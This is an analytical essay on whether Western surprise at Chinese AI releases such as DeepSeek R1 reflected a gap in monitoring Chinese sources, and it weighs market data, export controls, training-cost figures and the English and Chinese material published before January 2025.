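# Western surprises at Chinese AI progress as evidence of a monitoring gap

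## The claim of a monitoring gap and how a surprise could support it

Twice since the start of 2025, a Chinese company has released an artificial intelligence (AI) model that surprised much of the West. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, released R1 in January 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), a Stanford policy brief, recounts that the American chipmaker Nvidia then had the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. In July 2026, Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K3. Many observers, including the head of the American developer Anthropic, had not expected a Chinese model that good for another six months, according to Fortune (2026).

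Some commentators argue that these surprises happened because too few people in the West were looking for the available information or could read it. Monitoring here means the whole process from finding a source to getting a decision-maker to act on it, and a monitoring gap is a failure in that process that leaves available information unused. The language explanation is the narrower claim that the failure came from a shortage of people who read Chinese. The two are easy to confuse, but much of the evidence for a monitoring gap does not support the language explanation.

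### Chinese developers and American chips

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. On the American side, Gul sees the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek dates from 2023 and grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, makes the Qwen models. In September 2025 they overtook Meta's as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Moonshot makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. ByteDance, best known abroad for TikTok, has one of the strongest video generators.

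Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone may download, run and modify their weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's output. Chinese companies usually call this "open source", though *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, acknowledges that the term mostly means open weights. Open weights help monitoring a lot because outsiders can test a released model without trusting the developer's account of it. However, DeepSeek did not publish its training data, and weights that are already public give only hints about the next model. R1 was also a reasoning model, one trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers, and it had to match OpenAI's o1.

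In October 2022 the US government had restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training such models, and of the machines for making chips. Officials and analysts expected different things from these export controls, which affects what R1 could show. On the strong view, a country without enough advanced chips stays behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* partly attacks that assumption. On the weak view, controls cause delay. Michael Horowitz, one of the Council on Foreign Relations fellows whose comments Froman (2025) collected in *DeepSeek*, wrote that they "generally just buy you time". Someone who expected only delay had less reason to be shocked by R1. The think tank CSIS was judging the controls by the strong view when it called the release "contrary to what export controls promised" in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*.

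The US government still supports the controls, and in November 2026 it issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced chips, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Who makes the claim, and what they blame

Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg made one of the earliest versions of the claim in a column from the week of the sell-off, which Advisor Perspectives republished. She mainly blames American technology leaders for being insular and believing that China only copies. Her example is how quickly some in the West dismissed R1 after Microsoft said it was looking into whether DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models (a method known as distillation). More translators would not change that attitude. As "other factors", she names a language barrier, separate social media and a shrinking number of foreign reporters in China,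 and says that DeepSeek's earlier models "easily fell through the cracks" as a result. She adds that Chinese entrepreneurs have kept out of the spotlight since the government's crackdown on the technology industry.

*Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), by analysts at JPMorgan Chase's Center for Geopolitics, gives a different account. It describes an opaque environment that calls for several kinds of expertise, "ranging from semiconductor manufacturing to power generation". According to the report, analysts do not know which factors matter most or how they interact, and neither government, nor the companies under it, has any incentive to disclose progress or constraints. The true state of the competition therefore stays hidden until an event such as R1 reveals it. The report also criticizes the habit of tracking little besides chips and existing model designs and, like Thorbecke, the belief that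 China can imitate but not innovate. It does not include Chinese-language skill in its explanation of why assessment is hard. It proposes a wider framework, with indicators to watch in seven areas, including energy and finance.

"Opaque" is ambiguous here. *China's AI Involution*, published by the business school INSEAD's Knowledge site, also calls the Chinese AI ecosystem largely opaque to Western observers, but the same sentence credits China with far more patents and journal articles than the United States. A field that publishes so much is hardly hidden, even if other things make it hard to understand. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that Chinese researchers had in fact been "remarkably open", publishing papers, releasing software and talking to American journalists, and that the New York Times had run a headline about China closing the gap in July 2024. If the commentary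 is right, the opacity was mostly due to the observers themselves.

### Five steps from a source to a decision

Monitoring can be split into five steps: finding, translating, technical interpretation, attention and action. If a Chinese laboratory posts an account of a new training method, someone has to find it, which may take Chinese search terms and an account on a Chinese platform. If the text is in Chinese, someone has to translate it. A person who understands how developers train models then has to judge whether the method works and what it would save. Finally, an official or a fund manager with many other things to read has to notice that judgment and act on it, for example by revising a forecast or selling a share.

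Only finding and translating material directly require knowledge of Chinese. Later steps depend on it indirectly, because an engineer who works from translated extracts can interpret only what the translator selected. Even a perfect translation has no effect if the person who receives it cannot assess it or has no time to read it.

The first two steps also take much less work now. An AI agent does most of the compiling and drafting for the weekly digest in Tony Peng's newsletter Recode China AI, and Peng then checks and edits it. For the edition titled *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng 2026), the system tracked 132 stories, 68 of them in Chinese, in what Peng called a quiet week. This matters far more for the second surprise than for the first, because we can't assume that an analyst in 2024 had tools as good.

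Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation in Washington, argues that the government lacks technical analysis more than translation. In testimony to Congress, Fist (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips known, yet R1 still surprised Washington. The government had no analysis of its own, so its first reaction relied on what DeepSeek reported about itself. Fist wants a standing team that can use research papers and code to estimate what an unreleased model will be able to do, interpret foreign chip specifications, and combine this with intelligence. The team would need people who have worked on the largest models. He noted that such people are often in their twenties, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45. He does not list reading Chinese among the skills the team needs, though it would help with some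 of the chip documents.

According to a commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, analysts who followed Beijing's AI policies closely would have known to watch companies in Hangzhou. This version of the claim is closer to intelligence work and concerns both finding information and paying attention to it. It sets a low bar, because watching companies in one city requires much less than predicting R1.

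### Rival explanations and what each predicts

At least five explanations could account for Western surprise at Chinese AI progress. All could be partly true, but each implies something different about who should be surprised by a release and what the earlier record should contain.

| Explanation | Where the chain breaks | Whom the release should surprise | What the earlier record should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
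| Scarce language skill | Finding and translating | Westerners who cannot read Chinese, engineers included | Telling evidence in Chinese, little in English |
| Lack of attention | Attention and action | People who were not following the field, whatever they can read | Clear evidence in English too |
| Wrong assumptions about chips and money | Technical interpretation | Anyone who held the assumptions, Chinese readers included | Clear evidence that readers explained away |
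| Secrecy | Before the first step | Almost everyone outside the company, in China as well | Little in any language |
| Progress nobody could forecast | Nowhere | Everyone, perhaps the developers too | Signs of effort, nothing that settles the outcome |

Only the first three are monitoring gaps. In the other cases, no information was available to use, either because a company kept its results secret or because nobody could have known.

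The case for inattention rests on how much outsiders could see in advance. An article from the World Economic Forum (2025) traces the groundwork to a 2017 State Council plan and notes that by 2022 China was filing four times as many AI patents as the United States. This is decent evidence that a strong Chinese industry was coming, but poor evidence that anyone could have predicted DeepSeek in particular or the January 2025 date. Commentators tend to treat the two claims as the same.

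Wrong assumptions can mislead even a careful reader. Anyone convinced that a leading model needs the best chips and an enormous budget would have disbelieved a report of a cheap one, whether it was in Chinese or English. If this explains the surprise, the shock should have been mostly about cost. Rush Doshi, another of the fellows in Froman's collection, describes two camps that formed afterwards. The "downplayers" held that DeepSeek had a covert supply of advanced chips that it could not admit to. The "hypers" held that its engineers had learned to cope with scarcity, had obtained chips despite the controls, or both. If the downplayers were right, secrecy explains much of the surprise and the assumption about chips survives, but if DeepSeek managed with less, that assumption was wrong. Doshi, writing within days of the sell-off, thought it was too early to choose between the two camps.

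Unpredictable progress deserves more credit as an explanation for these surprises than it usually gets, partly because Western advances have surprised people in China too. Meinhardt and colleagues note that ChatGPT surprised many people in China in late 2022, and Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened there. Chinese AI researchers routinely read English, so a language barrier is a poor explanation for that surprise. In 2026, according to JPMorgan Chase, some in China were calling Anthropic's Mythos model a "reverse DeepSeek".

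Gul argues that China has a wider "surface area of strategic surprise" because capability is spread over so many companies, and that even seasoned China watchers often miss the next surprise. It may be easy to forecast that some Chinese laboratory will soon do well, but not which one. The events of January 2025 fit this explanation, since around the same time three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match o1, according to CSIS.

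Gul's article also contains an error that supports a more ordinary explanation. Gul writes that the food-delivery company Meituan entered the model race in June 2026, but a Meituan model was already tied for second among open-weight models in a ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduced in December 2025. Gul follows the subject closely enough to publish on it, yet overlooked a public leaderboard that was available in English.

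### When a surprise counts as evidence

A surprise supports the language explanation only if it was likelier under that explanation than under the rivals. Bayes' rule gives the size of the support:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the surprise if language was the main cause ÷ chance of the surprise if a rival was)

In an invented example, a reader initially gives the language explanation a 20% chance of being the main cause and the rivals 80% between them, which is odds of 1 to 4. A shock like R1's has an 80% chance of happening if language is the main cause. If it also has an 80% chance under the rivals, taken together, the ratio of the two chances is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the shock is no evidence for the language explanation. If it has only a 40% chance under the rivals, the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 4, and the probability of the language explanation rises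 from 20% to 33%.

The real ratio is probably close to 1, because we would expect startled markets under every row of the table. Each shock multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so a second shock with a ratio near 1 would also leave the odds almost unchanged. Estimating how often Western observers miss Chinese progress also requires counting the releases that startled nobody. In the December 2025 ranking, 22 open-weight models from five Chinese laboratories stood above the best American one, and R1 is only one entry in that list.

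The people who were not surprised provide better evidence. Suppose technically trained people who knew no Chinese expected R1, and that this had a 10% chance of happening if the language barrier was the main cause of the surprise and a 40% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is one quarter, so the odds that language was the main cause fall from 1:4 to 1:16, and the probability falls from 20% to about 6%.

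Something like this may have happened with DeepSeek. In a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast recorded in July 2025, the political scientist Amy Zegart recalled that DeepSeek had surprised markets, investors and the CIA but none of the AI faculty at Stanford, who had followed the company for a couple of years. Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist, described a meeting with people from American AI companies. R1 had surprised her and some of the other China specialists there, but not the company people. On the face of it, expertise in AI helped people anticipate DeepSeek's progress in a way that expertise on China did not.

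Two things weaken the inference. Both women were recalling what experts had told them after the event, when it is easy to feel that one saw it coming, and neither mentions a written forecast. Also, Thorbecke says nearly half of the world's top AI talent comes from China, so some of the unsurprised engineers, or the colleagues who told them about DeepSeek, could very likely read Chinese. A cleaner test would compare the accuracy of dated forecasts from two groups with similar technical knowledge, one that reads Chinese and one that does not.

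## Who was surprised by DeepSeek R1, and by what

Investors sold their shares about a month after DeepSeek published the cost figure that alarmed them. The delay makes their reaction useful evidence, because we can ask what people learned in late January that they could not have read in December.

R1 could surprise people in four ways. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, it seemed very cheap to make, its developer was Chinese, and anyone could download it for free. Commentary on the "DeepSeek shock" tends to treat these as one surprise, but different groups reacted to different ones, and a monitoring gap explains some of the reactions much better than others.

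### From the V3 report to the sell-off

In late December 2024, DeepSeek (2024) released V3, a general-purpose model, with a technical report in English. The report gave the model's size, the type and number of chips, the training hours and a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek rated V3 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report also named R1, because DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. Anyone who read the report over Christmas knew that DeepSeek had a reasoning model and roughly what its underlying model had cost to train.

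DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. US stock markets were closed that day, and investors hardly reacted for most of the week after trading resumed on 21 January. Machine-learning specialists noticed R1 immediately, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), while the wider public took another week. Zhao (2025) reports in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* that DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US store on Sunday 26 January. The stock sell-off came on Monday 27 January, and American Google searches for DeepSeek peaked on Tuesday 28 January.

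Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, puts the loss at $589 billion of market value and says the shares rose about 9% the next day. That rebound recovered a little under half of the loss, leaving the shares about 10% below where they started (0.83 × 1.09 ≈ 0.90). Gordon (2025), in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley’s AI lead*, puts the loss across all technology stocks at more than $1 trillion.

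Language does not easily explain the delay, because the training cost had been public in English for a month and investors had ignored it. Some of the delay was reasonable, since R1 gave investors new information in January. V3 had matched GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model, whereas R1 matched o1 on hard mathematics and science questions. R1 was also much cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for input and $2.19 for output, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60, about 27 times as much.

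But all of that was already public on 20 January, a week before the markets reacted. What changed in that week was mostly the number of people paying attention. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes the reaction as delayed until the first adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Waiting for outside analyses is sensible when a company reports its own results, and some investors may have understood the report in December but seen no reason to sell while nobody else was worried. Either way, the delay came from attention and technical interpretation, because people had already found and translated the material by the time R1 came out.

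### Investors reacted to the cost

The pattern of losses shows what worried investors. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared closing prices on Friday 24 January with those on Monday 27 January:

| Share or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX, an index of semiconductor shares | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
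| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Companies that sell chips lost the most. The most informative contrast is Meta, whose shares rose. Meta developed Llama, then the best-known American family of open-weight models, so a better free model from China competed with it directly. If investors had mainly feared Chinese capability, Meta's shares should have fallen. Their rise makes more sense if investors expected AI to need less hardware, because Meta buys so much of it. The fall in Alphabet's shares fits this explanation less well.

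Reports from the day support this reading. On the evening of 27 January, Gard (2025) wrote in *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* that the market was hastily revising its assumptions about the cost of AI and the demand for semiconductors. We can't learn much from share prices about the companies most exposed to a rival model, though, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time.

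Taboga makes no attempt to isolate R1's effect, and warns that the window fell in earnings season. Event studies try to do better by subtracting the return that a share would probably have earned anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from wider market movements

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over the chosen window. Zhao's study, a draft marked preliminary, uses six trading days, from 21 to 28 January. Its predictions account for the overall market and for the usual differences between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive ones. To identify which companies stood to gain from generative AI, Zhao counted related keywords in each company's earnings calls during 2023 and 2024 and split the sample at the median.

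Companies with high exposure, excluding those that sell AI models or hardware, gained about 1.2% relative to companies with low exposure. Zhao values that gain at roughly $200 billion across 733 companies. Developers of AI models and their hardware suppliers, by contrast, had a cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. This loss is smaller than Nvidia's 17% partly because it averages many companies and partly because the window includes the rebound of 28 January.

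Donald Trump took office on the day R1 was released, so Zhao checked whether something else could have produced the gain. Zhao found no significant result when splitting companies by how often they discussed tariffs, or when running the same test on the days before the release. The gains lasted at least a month, which suggests they were not just a brief burst of enthusiasm. A smaller conference paper, *Silicon Disruption* (2025), found a significant negative reaction in American semiconductor stocks.

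Chipmakers did suffer a shock, while companies that might use cheap AI gained. An event study can't establish whether investors lacked information or had it and misjudged it, so we have to look at the number they were reacting to.

### Where the $5.6 million came from

DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by multiplying the time its chips spent on training by an assumed rental price. The unit is the GPU-hour, one chip running for one hour. The chips were H800s, a slowed-down version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2,664,000 GPU-hours. Extending the length of text that the model could handle took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. At $2 an hour:

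(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = 2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips in the cluster it used, so the pre-training would have lasted about 54 days.

The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard training-cost formulas to a model of V3's design and arrives at about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly 10% below DeepSeek's total. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour. DeepSeek's total can apparently be explained without a secret trick or a false number.

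The trouble is that $5.576 million is the price of one successful training run, and it leaves out most of what it takes to get there:

- Earlier research and test runs. The report excludes these explicitly, in the sentence right after the total.
- Buying the chips. Mok estimates that the 10,000 older A100 chips DeepSeek reportedly bought would alone have cost close to $80 million.
- Salaries, buildings and anything else that is not chip time.
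- Turning V3 into R1. Taboga cites a later, peer-reviewed account that puts the computing for R1's reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, at about $294,000.
- Running the finished model for its users.

Nobody outside the company knew the full cost. Mok repeats a guess by unnamed experts, first reported by Reuters, that investment in chips for earlier stages could have exceeded $1 billion. Mok's article also prices 50,000 H800s at $50 million, or $1,000 each, which can't be right if an older A100 cost about $8,000.

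Many people misread the $5.576 million cost of V3's final training run. One common mistake was to attribute it to R1, as *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still does when it gives R1 a reported training cost of under $6 million. This happens to be nearly correct for the two models' final runs combined, since R1's $294,000 brings the total to $5.87 million. The more serious mistake was to treat the cost of a run as the cost of building a competitive AI company, and to compare it with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centers, which serve customers and train many models over several years.

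DeepSeek still looks very good when compared with other training runs, which is a fair comparison. Taboga cites Stanford AI Index estimates that put the cost of computing at about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, or between 14 and 34 times V3's figure. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a higher factor of 50, which would mean that comparable models cost around $280 million. Some of the difference arose because training became more efficient everywhere in the nearly two years between GPT-4 and V3.

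Better translation would not have prevented this misreading, because the number and its main exclusion were next to each other, in English, on the fourth or fifth page of a free document. Readers needed to know that developers run many experiments before the run they publish, and perhaps needed a few minutes. Corrections along these lines appeared within days of the sell-off.

Investors who read the figure correctly still had to make a hard forecast about demand for chips. If training becomes 20 times cheaper, companies may buy fewer chips, or they may train and use far more AI. The second is closer to what happened. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. This doesn't prove that selling in January 2025 was foolish, since the outcome was uncertain then. But the people who sold because they expected demand to collapse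 were wrong about the economics of chips, a question that reading more about DeepSeek could not have settled.

### Who cared that it was free

The free release mattered most to people who wanted to use or study a strong model rather than sell one. Zhao found larger gains among companies that were short of money and those with secrets to protect, such as companies that spent heavily on research. Both groups had reason to welcome a model they could run on their own machines without paying OpenAI or sending it their data. This suggests that openness was part of the news, though a very cheap closed model would also have helped the companies short of money.

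Academics were also pleased. Sebastian Mallaby, in Froman's collection, describes a dinner on the day of the sell-off at which machine-learning scientists were excited about R1 because they hoped cheaper methods would let them test ideas they had never had the money to try. R1's openness was less welcome at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, mused about making the company's own models open, according to Gordon.

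The release of R1's weights should have been the mildest of the four surprises, because it fit DeepSeek's usual practice. The company had released V3's weights only a month earlier.

### OpenAI expected the date but not the country

The best evidence about the remaining two surprises comes from Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies. At a Washington AI conference in June 2025, she said that her team had briefed senior US officials, including staff of the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out (Washington Times, 2025). The company put its lead over competitors at four to six months, and DeepSeek arrived five months later.

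OpenAI had given the officials an estimate of the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The estimate was about as accurate as such a forecast can be, but Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected that the first laboratory to catch up "was not a U.S. lab; it was a Chinese lab", and called this a "jarring moment" for the company, its competitors and the government.

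If Mulligan's account is right, OpenAI expected someone to reproduce its reasoning breakthrough by about the start of 2025, as DeepSeek did, so R1's capability was not what surprised the company. Officials who took the briefing seriously should have expected the same. They had a good estimate of how long the American lead over everyone would last, but they seem to have taken it to mean OpenAI's lead over other American companies.

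There are reasons for caution. Mulligan was speaking about five months after R1 came out, and her job gives her an interest in showing that OpenAI advises the government well. The newspaper cites no written record of the briefing, and one correct forecast with a two-month range could be luck. But Mulligan was admitting a mistake about China to an audience that cared about it, and people don't usually invent such admissions.

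She did not explain why OpenAI ruled out a Chinese follower or never considered one. It may have assumed that export controls had put Chinese laboratories out of the running, or it may have watched its American rivals more closely. Poor access to Chinese sources could have encouraged either error. Still, an estimate of "four to six months, and the follower may be Chinese" would have required only a list of the laboratories working on reasoning models. That list would have included several Chinese names, since according to CSIS three other Chinese laboratories announced rivals to o1 at around the same time.

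### What officials said

Named officials who said at the time that R1 shocked Washington are hard to find, although accounts of the episode often say it did. The Cipher Brief's commentary says that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", but names none. It infers that the intelligence agencies had not warned them, while acknowledging that most of the relevant work is classified. It also mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024. If so, parts of the government knew about the company for months without the information reaching senior policymakers.

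On the evening of the sell-off, CNN's *The Source with Kaitlan Collins* (2025) reported that President Trump had publicly called R1 a "positive development" and a "wake-up call" for the American technology industry. His stated reason, as Mok quotes it, was that companies would be able to spend less and, he hoped, get the same result.

Senators were more doubtful. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, relayed a suggestion that China might be lying, but acknowledged that China might have found a method that needed fewer chips and less electricity. He thought that the open release, if the technology was real, was good for American companies, which could build on it. Mike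 Rounds of South Dakota thought the United States was on the right track. Ted Cruz blamed the Biden administration's AI policies for impeding American leadership.

None of the four is quoted as saying that R1 had surprised him. Nearly a year later, Warner used the phrase "caught off guard" about a six-nanometer chip from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, according to Newsio's *‘Terrifying’: Why U.S. senator in top intel post wants more spying* (2025), a repost of a CNBC story. The remark is evidence that the government underestimated Chinese technology under export controls, but not evidence about DeepSeek.

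Other politicians responded by proposing restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calling for stronger export controls, and reports a bill from Senator Josh Hawley to cut off cooperation with China on AI. Both proposals fit what the two men already believed about China, so we can't infer much from them about what either had expected.

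Public statements are weak evidence here because officials have reason to hide their surprise, or to exaggerate it if they want a larger intelligence budget. Warner's question is more informative than an admission of surprise would have been. R1's weights had been available for a week, and testing them could answer much of what he was asking. Warner, a member of the committee that oversees American intelligence, either did not have that analysis or did not trust it.

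### China specialists

Gordon, who edits Fortune's Asia coverage, writes that DeepSeek took investors aback but surprised few long-term observers of China's economy, who had already seen Chinese companies catch up in solar panels, batteries and electric cars. This conflicts with Elizabeth Economy's recollection that R1 had surprised her and other China specialists. Both accounts can be true if the specialists expected Chinese industry to catch up in AI eventually but did not expect a model like R1 that winter. People who predict eventual success in every industry will rarely be surprised by it, but their predictions rarely help much in estimating when it will happen.

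Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is a more useful case because he writes ChinAI, a newsletter built on translations of Chinese writing about AI. He told Gordon that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong", referring to China's ability to produce such breakthroughs. If reading Chinese sources had been enough to prevent surprise, he should have been among the least surprised people in America.

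Ding's admission does not refute the language explanation, since he might have been even more wrong without the sources. He also said the narrative had begun to shift in the fall of 2024, when the gap was visibly closing among open models and Chinese companies were learning to train smaller models more efficiently.

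## What had been published about DeepSeek before January 2025

By the time R1 came out, a reader of English could have found DeepSeek's technical reports, prices and test scores, two long interviews with its founder, and news of a preview of R1. English articles about the project go back to April 2023, before it had a name.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money with High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. Xu (2023) reported in *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*, for the English edition of the Chinese financial news group Yicai, that the fund wanted to explore artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The trade outlet Hedgeweek passed the story on to Western fund managers in *Chinese quant scotches AI stock trading rumours*, but mainly as a denial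 that High-Flyer would replace its managers with software. Later in 2023, *Chinese quants redouble AI bets amid ChatGPT frenzy*, on Investing.com, mentioned High-Flyer's new research unit in one sentence.

Liang rarely spoke to the press. Yu interviewed him for Waves, a brand of the Chinese business site 36Kr, in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) and again in July 2024. Reuters counted only these two interviews in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025), a profile that Fidelity republished. ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter (distinct from Ding's ChinAI), translated the second interview in late November 2024 as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race* and the first on 9 December, so both were available in English six weeks before R1. Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020* says "And that's it" of the two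 interviews, and provides an older one with a High-Flyer executive to supplement them.

The other early Chinese items are mostly local news and official lists. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, gathered many of them in *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* (2025). In English, the research firm SemiAnalysis discussed DeepSeek's V2 model in the spring of 2024, as did Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI. Bloomberg and the Financial Times followed that summer.

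| Date | Item | Language | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2023 | Xu on High-Flyer's plan | English | The aim of AGI and the fund behind it |
| 23 May 2023 | Yu's first interview with Liang | Chinese | Aims, hiring policy, about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips |
| 3 November 2023 | Sina Finance on a new research site | Chinese | About 2,000 square meters in Beijing |
| From December 2023 | DeepSeek's work on Hugging Face | English | Models and papers to examine |
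| May 2024 | V2 and the price war | Both | A new design and a very low price |
| 7 May 2024 | SemiAnalysis on V2 | English | An unusually detailed technical paper |
| 13 May 2024 | Import AI on V2 | English | Engineers with rare skill on Nvidia chips |
| Mid-2024 | Bloomberg and Financial Times notices | English | Strong coding, an unusual design, low cost |
| 17 July 2024 | Yu's second interview with Liang | Chinese | Chip shortage, research bets, an estimate of China's lag in efficiency |
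| November 2024 | R1-Lite preview | Both | A reasoning model to compare with o1 |
| Late November 2024 | ChinaTalk's translation of the July interview | English | The same, plus a guess at a much larger chip stock |
| 9 December 2024 | ChinaTalk's translation of the 2023 interview | English | Aims, hiring and chips in Liang's words |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 technical report | English | Design, scores, chips and training cost |

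Later accounts get some of these dates wrong. Mok puts the release of V2 in June 2024, a month after SemiAnalysis reviewed it. A computer-generated timeline attached to Caixin Global's *What Is the DeepSeek Effect* (2025) dates Liang's founding of DeepSeek to November 2023. But the company register entries that the contractor Exovera reproduced in its profile of DeepSeek (2025) show a Beijing company on 16 May 2023 and its Hangzhou parent on 17 July.

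One of these errors affects the argument about warning signs. The Jamestown Foundation counts the Beijing company's inclusion among 30 organisations drafting a national data security standard as an early sign, citing a document dated 21 March 2023. The company did not exist until eight weeks after that date. The drafters' names were probably added to the file afterwards, in which case nobody could have seen this sign in March.

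### What English readers could know

DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, deserves more attention than it usually gets because it already combined strong performance with low cost, the combination that alarmed investors eight months later. Two design changes made it cheap to run. The first, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, compresses the numbers that a language model stores for all earlier tokens and uses to produce each new one. In a long conversation, these numbers fill much of a chip's memory. According to Yu, the method cut the memory needed to between 5% and 13% of what the most common method uses, so one chip can serve more people at once. The second was a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. V3 kept this design and uses about 5.5% of its parameters (37 billion of 671 billion) for any given token.

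DeepSeek charged 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, for V2 to process a million tokens. Yu put that at roughly a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's. Zhipu lowered the price of an entry-level model five days later. ByteDance then priced its flagship model to match DeepSeek's, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had to follow. Liang said he had not expected a price war and that DeepSeek still made a small profit at 1 yuan. If he was telling the truth, the low price came from the design rather than a subsidy. Outsiders could partly check this because DeepSeek had published the design.

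Technical readers in America noticed at once. SemiAnalysis called the V2 paper "probably the best one this year in terms of information and details shared". Clark wrote that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards" who understood how to program Nvidia's chips, and he expected Chinese models to become as familiar as Chinese drones and electric cars. Because Clark is a founder of Anthropic, it is hard to argue that the leading American laboratories had no warning about DeepSeek.

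Yu quoted both comments in Chinese in July 2024, and ChinaTalk translated them back into English in November. SemiAnalysis had originally praised how much DeepSeek disclosed, but by then its remark had become praise for the whole paper, which "may be the best one of the year". An English reader who relied on the Chinese interview would have learned of the remark six months late and in a slightly inaccurate form.

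The general press was slower to cover DeepSeek, but had done so by mid-2024. In an Institutional Investor opinion piece, the investment consultant Angelo Calvello quotes two mentions from that time. In one, Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg described a new DeepSeek coding model that had impressed much of the global technology community, and noted the developers' claim to have built it at a fraction of American costs despite the chip restrictions. In January 2025 Thorbecke wrote that DeepSeek's earlier models had easily fallen through the cracks, although she had covered one of them herself, in English, with no effect on the market.

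The other notice is from the Financial Times, where Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, called the design of DeepSeek's model "very unique" and said it matched well-known American models at a lower cost. The news site Ben's Bites listed a Financial Times article about V2 under a heading that described the model as one that "costs less than rivals and ranks among the top in the world". Fund managers read the Financial Times, so they would have learned that a Chinese hedge fund had built a cheap and very good model, although they could infer little about the cost of training V2 from the price of using it.

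DeepSeek's R1-Lite preview, released in November 2024, was public evidence that the company was strong at reasoning. V2 and V3 were ordinary chatbot models, so someone who had closely followed only those could still have thought that DeepSeek was far behind. ChinaTalk introduced its first translation by saying that the R1-Lite preview had beaten o1 on several reasoning benchmarks, and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". Some doubt was reasonable, because OpenAI had only released a preview of o1 at that point and DeepSeek was reporting its own scores. But the claim that a Chinese company could compete with OpenAI on reasoning was available in English two months before R1, and it named the company.

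### What the Chinese sources added

Knowledge of Chinese gave readers some advantage on three subjects: what DeepSeek wanted to achieve, whom it hired and how many chips it had.

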